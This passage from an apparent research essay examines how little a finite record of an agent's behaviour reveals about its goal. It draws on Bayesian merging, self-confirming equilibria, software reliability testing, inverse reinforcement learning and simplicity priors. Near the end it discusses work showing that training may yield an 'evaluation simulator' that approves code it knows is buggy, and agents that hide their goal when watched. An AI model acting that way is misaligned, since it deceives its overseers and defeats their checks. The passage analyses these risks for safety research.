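Suppose the coin stays at 10 for $N$ episodes and then lies at 0 once. The observer knows this schedule, and the agent makes no mistakes and is heading for the right end. The observer assigns a probability of 0.9 to the agent turning left in the episode with the coin at 0, but the agent is certain to go right. So $d_n$ is 0.9 before the first episode and still 0.9 after the $N$th, and it drops to zero only after the agent has walked away from the coin. The theorem holds however large $N$ is, but convergence comes too late to help predict that episode.

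The proof in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"* (Miller and Sanchirico, 1996) makes this gap easy to see. Whenever two observers disagree by more than some fixed amount, they can make a bet that both expect to win. If they disagree infinitely often, they can make infinitely many such bets, and by the law of large numbers each is certain of coming out ahead on average. They then disagree about what is possible, which absolute continuity rules out. The contradiction requires infinitely many disagreements, so the theorem still allows a million large ones, even though a single one can be enough to cause harm.

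The theorem also puts no limit on how long merging can take. In a simulation in QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online economics lecture, one observer starts out expecting heads in about one toss out of nine and the other in about eight out of nine. Across 80 simulated sequences, $d_n$ still averaged 0.489 after 500 tosses and 0.299 after 2,000. $d_n$ is a strict measure because it covers every event in the infinite future. The two observers' forecasts of the next toss differ by little more than one percentage point after 500 tosses. Merging was slowest in sequences where heads came up less than 0.4% of the time, because the second observer had thought such a coin extremely unlikely and needed a lot of data to accept it.

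If absolute continuity fails, more data may never help. QuantEcon gives the example of two people watching a coin, one certain that it lands heads 30% of the time and the other certain that it does so 75% of the time. Neither ever updates, and $d_n$ stays at 1. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging. An observer can easily violate it by leaving the true goal off the list of candidates. Someone who considered only "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" for the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied would have left out the true goal.

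Miller and Sanchirico think the condition is much stronger than it looks. With finitely many possible outcomes, it only requires that people not be dogmatic. But if a coin is tossed forever, even someone who treats all sequences of heads and tails alike is certain that half the tosses will be heads, and so rules out every biased coin. They suggest picturing all possible histories as a tree, with a set of probabilities at each fork. If two people filled in those probabilities fork by fork, there would be no reason for their numbers to become more alike further along the tree.

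An observer can apply what they learn at one fork to another only if their prior beliefs connect the two. A goal hypothesis provides such a connection. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" predict the same behaviour with the coin at 10, which the record confirms, but they connect it to different behaviour with the coin at 0.

### Beliefs that nothing contradicts

Game theorists have studied the same problem among people trying to predict each other. A firm might stay out of a market because it believes the firm already there would start a ruinous price war. Each year it stays out and correctly predicts that there will be no price war, but its belief about what would happen if it entered may be quite wrong.

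*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) gives this a general definition. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player does what is best given their beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about the play that occurs but may be wrong about situations that never arise. Players can repeat such an equilibrium indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) describe the concept as a formal account of how such mistaken beliefs persist.

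*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) considers players who repeatedly play the same game and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning they give positive probability to the strategy the opponent is really using, the players eventually predict the future play of the game accurately. The result rests on Blackwell and Dubins' theorem and has the same limit, because the players learn to predict only the play that will actually take place. The firm outside the market could give a 10% chance to a peaceful response and still stay out forever if a price war would be costly enough. It would predict every year correctly, but its estimate would remain at 10% even if the response would in fact be peaceful.

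Players who know their opponents' payoffs can sometimes predict how those opponents would respond to something new. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) use this kind of reasoning to refine self-confirming equilibrium. If the outside firm knew that a price war would cost its rival more than sharing the market, it could conclude that the rival would not start one. An observer trying to infer an agent's goal can't use this method because they don't know the agent's payoffs.

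Learning agents can have the same problem when they are uncertain about their environment. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical ideal of such an agent. It starts with a prior that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate, updates by Bayes' rule, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any such environment. A counterexample in Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that this is false in general, because whether AIXI does so can depend on its prior.

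An agent with a "dogmatic" prior strongly believes that if it ever departs from some arbitrary policy, it will get no reward for the rest of time. As long as the policy earns some reward, the agent keeps to it and never finds out whether the punishment is real. Its forecasts become accurate for the actions it takes, which researchers call *on-policy* convergence, but this doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts for the actions it avoids. An agent with such a belief about stepping left in a corridor would walk right for ever, even if the left side were harmless.

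Deliberate exploration can help. In Thompson sampling, for example, an agent occasionally picks one of its hypotheses at random, favoring the more probable ones, and acts for a while as if it were true. A dogmatic agent that did this would eventually step left. Someone who only watches another agent can't explore this way, because the agent and its environment determine which situations come up.

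### The rule of three

The observer could give up on identifying the goal and ask only how often the agent will fail. Statistics has a simple answer for records with no failures at all. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ trials in a row succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \;\approx\; \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{n}.$$

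If the failure rate were higher than $3/n$, a clean record of length $n$ would have had less than a 5% chance. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule of three to surgeons when there are more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a certain complication can put an upper limit of 3% on its rate, with 95% confidence.

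For a thousand clean episodes in the corridor, the limit on the failure rate is 0.3%. Suppose the agent is heading for the right end, and the coin lies on the left in one episode out of a thousand on average, but in none of the recorded ones. The agent's true failure rate is then 0.1%, which is within the limit. But if people use the agent where the coin lies on the left nine times out of ten, it fails 90% of the time, which is 300 times the limit.

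The derivation uses the same $p$ for every trial, so it covers only future episodes drawn from the same mix of situations as the record. It also does not hold if an agent that conceals its goal can tell which episodes people are watching. To bound the failure rate when the coin is on the left, the observer needs a failure-free record of those episodes. Sixty would lower the bound to 5%, but if one episode in a thousand has the coin on the left, collecting sixty means watching about 60,000 episodes.

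### Failure-free hours

Engineers who certify software for aircraft and nuclear plants have faced this problem for decades, with failure rates far lower than 0.3%. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what someone may conclude from a long test without a single failure. They assume that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate, and that the observer starts by treating all rates alike. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of getting through another $t$ hours is

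$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t \text{ hours}) \;=\; \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

Software that has run without failure for some time therefore has only a 50% chance of surviving as long again. To establish a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, someone would first have to test the software for a billion hours.

An observer who starts with more confidence can reach a conclusion sooner, but most of that conclusion then comes from the starting confidence. Littlewood and Strigini looked for prior beliefs under which a thousand-hour test would give software even odds of surviving a million hours. Under one such prior, the observer already gave the software a 45.8% chance before the test, and under another 49.9%, so the test added at most a few percentage points.

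All of this assumes that the tests resemble the software's actual use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, and that engineers had no way to predict its reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. Engineers can't test software as they would a bridge, by applying a heavier load than it will ever carry and reasonably inferring that it will bear lighter ones, because software fails on particular combinations of events and not when some measurable stress gets too high. Changes in the corridor are just as abrupt, since an agent heading for the right end collects the coin at every position from 10 down to 6 and misses it at every position from 4 down to 0.

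Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to directly test a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight. The average time to a failure is about ten billion hours, so seeing one would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

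Designers have tried to avoid such tests by having separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each output. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about once in ten billion hours. But the teams may have made some of the same mistakes, and two versions may then fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting a hundred years would probably show no joint failure in either case.

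That century without a joint failure would be weak evidence that the versions fail independently. It contains about 876,000 hours, and the chance of seeing no joint failure in that time is about 92% if the versions share faults and nearly 100% if they are independent. The likelihood ratio is about 1.09, so by Bayes' rule an observer who began at 9 to 1 for independence would end at less than 10 to 1. Butler and Finelli add that experiments on less reliable programs have found the independence assumption false. In one, 27 versions ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. Those programs failed often enough for a test to detect this, but a highly reliable system would not.

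When two goals agree exactly in every situation an agent has visited, another failure-free episode is no evidence about which one it has. In this respect, goal inference compares unfavourably with software testing, where each failure-free hour is at least slight evidence of a lower failure rate if the tests resemble actual use.

### Small probabilities and large losses

If an observer can't raise the odds above 9 to 1, whether those odds are good enough depends on the stakes. Suppose an owner earns one coin from each ordinary episode, and the agent will eventually face a situation in which acting on the wrong goal costs 10,000 coins. A 10% chance of the wrong goal means an expected loss of 1,000 coins, as much as a thousand ordinary episodes earn. If the odds for the right goal were 999 to 1, the expected loss would be only 10 coins, but it would be 1,000 again if the mistake cost a million.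 The length of the record doesn't affect the expected loss unless some of its episodes separated the goals.

Using the limit from the rule of three instead would make the risk look much smaller, because the 0.3% from a thousand clean episodes gives an expected loss of 30 coins. People often use such a limit to be cautious, but Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that this can backfire when the number is used in a further prediction or a decision. They advise being candid about prior beliefs and carrying the full uncertainty into the calculation. The owner would then have to justify the 10% on other grounds, since no number of ordinary episodes can support it.

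Repetition can also turn a small probability into a large one. Littlewood and Strigini note that airliners are usually required to have no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, yet at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Since testing can't confirm even that rate, they suggest designing the software's surroundings so that nobody has to rely on it failing so rarely. British nuclear power guidelines at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in every 10,000 demands, and plants had separate safety mechanisms for when it did.

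## What does a record imply about situations the agent never entered?

A record can contain information about places the agent never went. Suppose an agent is heading for an exit. The direct path takes 2 steps and crosses a red cell, while a detour around the red cell takes 4. Each step costs the agent 1, and it can see both routes. It takes the detour. If crossing the red cell is worth $v$ to the agent, the direct path is worth $-2+v$ and the detour $-4$, leaving out the exit itself, which adds the same amount to both. An agent that picks the better route must therefore have

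$$-4 \;\ge\; -2 + v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v \;\le\; -2.$$

This is enough to predict that the agent would also take a detour of 3 steps. But the inequality limits $v$ only from above. Values of $-3$ and $-1{,}000$ both fit, but they lead to different choices if the detour takes 10 steps. An agent with $v = -3$ would cross the red cell, while one with $v = -1{,}000$ would still go around. If the observer sees the agent cross the red cell to avoid a 10-step detour, $v$ is at least $-8$, so it lies between $-8$ and $-2$.

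The known penalty for each step lets the observer put a minimum number on the agent's dislike of the red cell. Without it, the observer could conclude only that the agent dislikes the red cell at least as much as two extra steps. The inference also depends on the agent's beliefs, because an agent that mistook the red cell for a wall would take the detour whatever it wanted.

### One inequality for every action the agent passed up

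Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell turned this kind of comparison into a general method in 2000. As Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, they assumed finitely many states, a reward that depends only on the state, and an observer who knows the agent's optimal action in each state. Let $a^*$ be that action in state $s$ and $a$ any other action. Let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the chance that $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ the discounted reward the agent collects from $s'$ onward. For every state and every alternative action,

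$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a^*)\,V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

A reward function explains an agent's behaviour if each action the agent took leads somewhere at least as good, on average, as any other action would have. There are always many such reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore looked for one that made the observed policy beat its alternatives by as much as possible. This gives a usable answer, but the behaviour is no more evidence for that reward function than for the others.

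In the corridor with the coin at 10, the record covers cells 5 to 9 and gives one inequality for each. At cell 5, going left must be worth no more than going right. Both ends are five steps away, so if the right end is worth 1 to the agent, the left end is worth at most 1. This rules out an agent that prefers the left end. It does not constrain the case where the coin lies at 0, because no moves could have led the agent there, so it never had a chance to turn that situation down.

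### A shopper at new prices

Economists draw the same kind of inference from purchases. Suppose apples cost 1 dollar and loaves of bread 2 dollars, and a shopper with 10 dollars buys 4 apples and 3 loaves. On the next trip, apples cost 2 dollars and loaves 1 dollar, and the shopper has 11 dollars, just enough to buy the same basket again. If their tastes haven't changed, they always prefer having more, and they spend everything, they will not buy more than 4 apples. Five apples and a loaf, for example, would have cost only 7 dollars on the first trip, so the shopper could have bought that and more but preferred the old basket, which they can still afford. They might still buy anything from 4 apples and 3 loaves to no apples and 11 loaves.

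Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases fits some utility function of this kind exactly when it contains no such contradictions, including ones that run through a chain of several purchases. Hal Varian showed in 1982 how to work out which baskets at new prices are consistent with past purchases. The range of consistent baskets can widen abruptly. If the shopper has 10 dollars on the second trip instead of 11, they can't afford the old basket, and every way of spending the money is consistent with the first purchase.

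### Which states stay unconstrained

Ng and Russell's method assumes that the agent's action is known in every state, but a record covers only the states the agent visited. Skalse and colleagues work out what an observer could learn from an unlimited record of an optimal agent. In states that the agent could have reached but did not, the reward can vary greatly, though not arbitrarily. A side room that the agent always walks past might contain a reward of 1,000, as long as going through the door carries a larger penalty. The record limits only the combined value of going through the door and being in the room. If someone puts the agent inside the room or removes the penalty, that limit no longer helps to predict what the agent will do.

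In states that the agent could not have reached, the reward can be anything. The corridor with the coin at 0 is such a state, even though the cells look the same and the agent has the same two moves. An observer who expects the agent to go left there is assuming that its reward follows the coin.

### When behaviour identifies the reward

An agent that always takes its best action shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, gives away more. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch study agents of this kind, which get a bonus for varying their behaviour. The probability that such an agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ is

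$$\pi(a\mid s) \;=\; \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ and acting well afterwards, $V(s)$ is the value of being in $s$, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the agent favours variety. With enough data, the observer learns all these probabilities exactly.

Even knowing the probability of each action in every state doesn't determine the reward. With 10 states and 2 actions, there are 20 unknown rewards, one for each action in each state. The two probabilities in a state add up to 1, so the observer learns only 10 independent numbers, and 10 unknowns remain. Cao and colleagues prove that the observer can assign any value to each state and find exactly one reward function that produces both those values and the observed behaviour.

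$Q$ combines the immediate reward with everything that comes later, so an agent's choice to go through a door doesn't show whether it likes the hallway behind it or the garden at the far end. Watching a less patient agent with the same tastes would help, because the garden would attract it less and the hallway about as much. Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. The environments must differ enough that no adjustment to the state values could account for the change in behaviour. If they are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated probabilities can lead to large errors in the reward.

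Some environments are informative enough on their own, but not all are. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) considers agents of the same type in environments without chance, over a fixed number of steps. Suppose a mouse on a chessboard has to move at every step, and each move takes it from a black square to a white one or back. Adding 5 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 5 from every black one changes the undiscounted total by the same amount for every path of a given length from a given starting square. The mouse's preferences among those paths stay the same, so its behaviour can't reveal the change.

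Kim and colleagues prove that this kind of rhythm is the only obstacle in environments where the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere, provided that the episodes are long enough. They advise neuroscientists who want to infer what a mouse values to build a maze where the mouse can stay in place, which breaks the rhythm. Randomness can still prevent the inference. For example, if every move drops the mouse in a random cell, its choices give no evidence about which cells it likes.

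These results avoid the problem of unvisited situations by assuming an unlimited record of an agent that takes every action with some probability. Such an agent eventually visits every state it can reach, so the record contains all of them. A real record is finite, and an action that the agent takes once in a million steps will probably not appear in a thousand episodes. Cao and colleagues point out that states the agent can't reach remain unidentified even with an unlimited record. For example, the corridor agent can't reach a state where the coin is somewhere else, however often it steps the wrong way, because it never moves the coin.

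### Carrying an inferred reward to a changed environment

Skalse and Abate's result means that predictions of behaviour from an inferred reward may be badly wrong once the effects of actions change. For example, suppose pulling a lever turns on a green light or a red light with equal chance. One agent gets a reward of 0 from either light, and another gets 50 from green and $-50$ from red. Both expect 0 from the lever, so they treat it alike. If the chance of green rises to 60%, the first agent still expects 0 but the second expects 10. With rewards of $x$ and $-x$, the second agent would expect $0.2x$, which can be any number depending on $x$.

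Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If an action's effects differ even slightly between the two environments, then for any value, some reward function fits everything in the old environment and gives the action that expected reward in the new one. This is true even if the observer knows the agent's exact $Q$-values as well as its behaviour. The theorem requires that rewards can depend on where an action leads. If they depend only on the current state and action, exact $Q$-values determine them completely, although behaviour alone still may not.

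When the agent can reach very different states in the two environments, the inferred reward in the new states depends mostly on the inference method's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some of the rewards that fit the record and not others. Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting behaviour from several environments, which agrees with what Cao and colleagues found.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

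So far the agent has understood how its environment works, and only its goal has been in doubt. Bellot and colleagues study the reverse case. The observer knows the agent's utility, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent makes whichever decision it expects to give the highest utility. The agent forms its expectations using a *world model*, a set of cause-and-effect relations that the observer can't see. The observer has unlimited data on the circumstances, the decisions and their outcomes, including the outcomes of decisions the agent rarely makes.

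The agent is *grounded* in an environment if its beliefs about what would follow each decision there are correct. Grounding is an assumption, though a reasonable one for an agent with plenty of practice in that environment. After a change to the environment, the agent is *weakly predictable* if the observer can rule out at least one decision whatever world model the agent has, as long as the model fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

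Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, to help as many patients as possible. Blood pressure, which also affects the outcome, is at level 0 or level 1. Patients belong to five equally common types, which nobody can observe. The table shows the outcomes during training, which are the same under two world models, A and B. It also shows each model's predictions for what happens if a second drug holds every patient's blood pressure at level 1.

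| Patient type | Usual level | Helped in training by 0 / by 1 | Model A, level held at 1: 0 / 1 | Model B, level held at 1: 0 / 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| **Share helped** | | **0.4 / 0.6** | **0.2 / 0.8** | **0.8 / 0.4** |

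In training, an agent with either model prefers treatment 1. When patients also take the second drug, an agent with model A still chooses treatment 1, but an agent with model B switches to treatment 0. Both agents want patients to recover, and both are right about everything in the data. The models agree on patients of types 1 and 4, who were already at level 1, and disagree on the other three types, whom nobody has seen at that level.

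The *preference gap* $\Delta_{1>0}$ is how much more utility the agent expects from treatment 1 than from treatment 0 in the new environment. It could be anywhere from $-1$ to 1 if the observer had no data. The data raise its lowest possible value to

$$\min \Delta_{1>0} \;=\; P_1(\text{level 1, helped}) + P_0(\text{level 1, not helped}) - 1 \;=\; 0.4 + 0.2 - 1 \;=\; -0.4.$$

Here $P_1$ and $P_0$ are the probabilities in training under each treatment. In the worst case for treatment 1, it helps only the 40% of patients it helped at level 1 in training, while treatment 0 helps 80%, everyone except the 20% for whom it failed at that level. Model B predicts these same rates. With the treatments swapped, the same calculation gives $0.2 + 0 - 1 = -0.8$. The observer can rule out a treatment only if the gap in favour of the other one is positive under every model that fits. Neither minimum gap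 is positive, so the agent is not even weakly predictable.

### How often the new condition occurred in the record

Theorem 1 of Bellot and colleagues states exactly when an observer can rule out a decision after someone fixes a condition such as blood pressure. If the outcome is either success or failure and the agent has no other information about the case, decision $d^*$ is out if and only if some alternative $d$ satisfies

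$$P_d(z,\text{success}) + P_{d^*}(z,\text{failure}) \;>\; 1,$$

where $z$ is the condition that someone will now fix. Neither term can be larger than the share of past cases in which $z$ occurred by itself. If the decision doesn't affect that share, $z$ must have occurred in more than half of them. In the medical example it occurred in only 40%, so no pattern of successes and failures could have ruled out either treatment.

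Suppose instead that 90% of patients had been at level 1, and that among them treatment 1 helped everyone and treatment 0 failed for four out of five. The minimum gap in favour of treatment 1 would be $0.9 + 0.72 - 1 = 0.62$, so the observer could be sure that the agent would choose treatment 1. If no patient had been at level 1, the first two terms would be 0 and the minimum would be $-1$, the same as with no data. Similarly, a record in which the coin was always at 10 provides no data about a coin at 0.

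The test is strict because it allows for every world model that fits. In some of them, patients whose blood pressure is at level 1 because of a drug respond quite differently from patients who were already at that level. If the agent and the observer both knew that no hidden factor affected both blood pressure and recovery, the success rates among level-1 patients would carry over to the new environment. Those rates were 100% for treatment 1 and 50% for treatment 0, so the agent would choose treatment 1. But the observer could not get this knowledge about medicine and the agent's beliefs from the record of treatments and outcomes.

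The bounds also get wider if the agent's beliefs about its training environment are only roughly right. When Bellot and colleagues let those beliefs differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the two minimum gaps fell from $-0.4$ and $-0.8$ to about $-0.55$ and $-0.88$.

### More environments, and changes nobody has described

Under Theorem 2, an observer of an agent grounded in several environments can use whichever environment gives the best bound for each decision. Suppose the new environment will hold both blood pressure and diet fixed, and that in the original record 70% of patients had the right blood pressure and 70% had the right diet, independently. Only 49% had both, just too few to rule out any treatment. In a trial that fixed the diet alone, 70% would have both, and the minimum gap could be as high as $0.7 + 0.7 - 1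 = 0.4$. A trial can therefore be useful without completely reproducing the new situation, as long as it makes that situation more common.

At the opposite extreme, Theorem 3 shows that if the agent learns that something about its environment has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the record contains. The minimum preference gap is $-1$ for every pair of decisions. For example, a hospital might tell the agent that the causes of its patients' blood pressure have changed without saying how.

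Even partial information about the change can help. In another version of the medical example, the agent moves to an older population and knows that 90% of patients there are at level 1, but not why. For patients at that level, the minimum gap in favour of treatment 1 is at least $-0.55$, while the minimum gap in favour of treatment 0 could still be $-1$. If all patients were at level 1, the limits would again be $-0.4$ and $-0.8$.

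Some questions concern situations that no experiment could create. For example, a regulator might ask whether the agent believes a patient would have done equally well under the same treatment had they been in a different group. Bellot and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour leaves the answer almost entirely open. If treatment 1 helps 60% of the patient's actual group, the difference the agent expects a change of group to make could be anything from $-0.6$ to 0.4. This range always includes zero and has a width of 1, so behaviour can't show that the agent considers its decisions unfair in this sense, or that it considers them close to fair.

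### When the utility is a proxy

All these theorems assume that the observer knows the agent's utility and can see its values in the data. They therefore put a limit on prediction in the easier case, where nobody doubts the goal. Bellot and colleagues also consider an agent that has adopted its own measure of recovery, $Y^*$, in place of the intended one, $Y$. Without any assumption about how the two are related, the observer can predict nothing. So they assume that whenever $Y$ counts a patient as helped, $Y^*$ does so too with probability at least $\alpha$, at either level of blood pressure. The minimum gap in favour of treatment 1 is then at least

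$$\alpha\,P_1(\text{level 1, helped}) - 1.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$ this gives $-0.64$, and the corresponding figure for treatment 0 is $-0.82$. With $\alpha = 0$, both are $-1$.

The limit drops from $-0.4$ to $-0.64$, and with the proxy it can never rise above zero, because neither $\alpha$ nor the probability can exceed 1. An observer who knows only this about the proxy therefore can't rule out any treatment, however often the new condition occurred. This is true even if $\alpha = 1$, since the agent's measure might also count patients as helped when they were not. If the observer also knew that $Y^*$ recognised at least 90% of failures as failures, the limit would be $0.9 \times (0.4 + 0.2) - 1 = -0.46$. In the case where 90% of patients were at level 1, the same calculation gives $0.9 \times (0.9 + 0.72) - 1$, or about 0.46, and the observer could rule out treatment 0 despite the proxy.

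Friedl and colleagues object that this covers only proxies that stay correlated with the true utility when the environment changes. Bellot and colleagues had already answered that the observer doesn't need to know how the proxy and the true utility are related in the new environment, because the bounds allow for every possibility there. But their assumption must hold in past cases where the new condition occurred, and the observer needs many of them. The corridor record has none. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" match perfectly throughout it, so $\alpha$ is 1, but the probability it multiplies is zero.

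### What training can guarantee

Friedl and colleagues prove that good feedback can't guarantee that training gives an agent the right goal from the start. Their Lemma 1 concerns a training method that may produce any agent whose behaviour is optimal on all the training distributions. If the environment is ambiguous between the training objective $U$ and another utility $\tilde U$ that substantially diverges from it elsewhere, the method may produce an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ in new situations and does very badly by the standard of $U$.

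The proof uses an agent that pursues $\tilde U$ perfectly everywhere. The two utilities have the same optimal policies in training, so this agent is also optimal for $U$ there, and the method may produce it. Outside training, there is some distribution on which every optimal policy for $\tilde U$ scores very poorly on $U$, so this agent does too. In the corridor, this agent always walks right.

They apply the lemma to *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things its developers can't check. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most probable, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer its evaluator believes. In the example of the engineer who labels code, Theorem 5.2 covers the case in which the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If training favors neither an honest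 agent nor a simulator, it may produce the simulator, which would approve code that it knows has a bug.

Langosco and colleagues could correct their CoinRun agents by moving the coin during training, because they could reward the agents correctly wherever the coin was. But the engineer can't label the bugs that would distinguish honesty from simulation, because those are the bugs the engineer misses.

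Adding such code to the training data could make matters worse. Friedl and colleagues call an evaluator's mistakes *learnable* if the agent can tell from what it sees that the evaluator's answer will probably be wrong. Suppose the engineer always approves programs with a certain kind of timing bug. An agent that reports this bug loses reward every time, so the optimal policy is not to report it. Under their Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because the agent can't predict them and may still do best by giving its honest opinion.

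### How much rests on indifference

Theorem 5.1 follows from what training rewards, but Theorem 5.2 depends on training being indifferent between the honest agent and the simulator. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy as indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. The definition doesn't mention probabilities, so a method that produced a simulator once in a billion runs would meet it, as would one that produced a simulator every time without the developers knowing.

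This makes the result hard to escape but limits what it can predict. Only one of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 white-line agents was both highly capable and strongly drawn to the gem, so training clearly did not make all the fitting goals equally likely. The theorem concerns only guarantees, and that one agent is enough to defeat a guarantee. Someone deciding whether to use a trained agent would care whether the chance of the wrong goal was 1 in 512 or 1 in 2, but the theorem doesn't give that probability.

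The theorem may not apply to developers who know more about their training method. Suppose an algorithm searches a fixed list of agents and returns the first one that fits all the feedback. If the honest agent comes before the simulator on the list, the algorithm never returns the simulator, even though it uses only feedback on behaviour. The paper's abstract says that no strategy of this kind produces an honest agent with certainty. Without the condition of indifference, that claim is too strong, because this algorithm produces the honest agent every time. Developers who haven't seen the list just have no reason to be certain that it will.

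Better scores in training can't supply that reason. A developer could keep training until the agent passes a capability threshold, which Friedl and colleagues give as an example of a strategy that is not indifferent. But the threshold only screens out agents that perform worse, and the honest agent and the simulator both perform perfectly. The developer needs either grounds for thinking that the learning method tends toward the honest agent or a way to give feedback on something besides behaviour. For such feedback, Friedl and colleagues suggest looking to interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network.

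## Is the simpler goal the likelier one?

If the coin is at cell 10 in every episode, an observer who starts with odds of 9 to 1 for "reach the coin" will keep those odds however many episodes they watch. The odds are only as good as the reasons for starting with them, and people most often cite simplicity. According to Occam's razor, if two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the simpler one is more likely to be true.

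### Measuring simplicity in bits

Computer scientists measure the simplicity of a hypothesis by its *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest program that writes it out. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that gives a program of length $\ell$ a weight of $2^{-\ell}$. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, suggests picturing this roughly as feeding random bits to a computer. Any particular 20-bit program then comes up about once in a million tries. If "reach the coin" takes 20 bits and "reach the right end" takes 23, the prior odds are

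$$\frac{P(C)}{P(E)} = \frac{2^{-20}}{2^{-23}} = 2^3 = 8.$$

Each bit by which one goal's program is shorter than another's doubles the odds in its favor. The weights of programs that describe the same goal add up, so having many descriptions also makes a goal more likely.

Some preference for short descriptions is unavoidable. There are infinitely many possible goals and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so nearly all the long ones must have tiny probabilities. But this doesn't imply that a particular goal with a 20-bit description is more probable than a particular goal with a 23-bit one.

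The lengths also depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in word for "coin" might give the lengths above. Another language might have words only for directions and pixel colours, which would suit a program whose only input is an image. In that language, a program for "reach the coin" has to describe what a coin looks like, so it might take 23 bits while "reach the right end" takes 20. The odds are then 1 to 8, although the agent and its record are the same.

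### Why the constant doesn't wash out

Defenders of the simplicity prior answer with the *invariance theorem*. Let $K_L(x)$ be the description length of $x$ in language $L$. For any two general-purpose languages $L$ and $M$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_L(x) - K_M(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every } x.$$

This holds because a programmer can write an interpreter for $M$ in $L$. Any program in $M$ then runs in $L$ with the interpreter in front of it, and the interpreter is the same length for every program. The same argument works with $L$ and $M$ swapped.

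The constant $c$ doesn't depend on $x$, but it can be arbitrarily large. Since changing the language can change the length of each goal by up to $c$, it can change the difference between two goals by up to $2c$. If $c$ is 50 bits, a goal that is 3 bits shorter in one language could be 97 bits longer in another.

Informative data soon make up for this. If the agent sets off in the wrong direction 1% of the time, an episode with the coin on the left changes the odds by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits. Fifteen such episodes would outweigh a 97-bit disadvantage if the agent's mistakes are independent. Episodes with the coin at 10 provide zero bits, however many there are, so if the agent has met only those, the choice of language affects the final odds as much as it affected the initial ones.

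Neth discusses the reply that observers who use different languages will converge as they see more data. The proof uses the kind of merging result that Blackwell and Dubins established, which covers only forecasts of the sequence the observers actually watch. Neth also objects that no computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior exactly, so anyone using it has to approximate it, and different computable approximations don't always converge.

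In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) derives a guarantee that holds for every sequence of data. Suppose an observer averages the predictions of many hypotheses, giving hypothesis $i$ an initial weight of $w_i$. The observer's *log loss* on each prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. However long the sequence is, their total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log_2 w_i$.

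If the agent's true goal has a weight of $2^{-23}$, the observer loses at most 23 bits more than someone who knew the goal from the start. Averaged over a million episodes, this is almost nothing, but the whole loss may fall on one episode. The bound therefore allows the observer to assign a probability of only one in eight million to the agent's actual choice in a decisive situation. An observer with odds of 8 to 1 for the coin assigns a probability of 1/9 to the agent walking away from it, and loses about 3.2 bits if the agent does, which is well within the bound.

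### Goodman's new riddle

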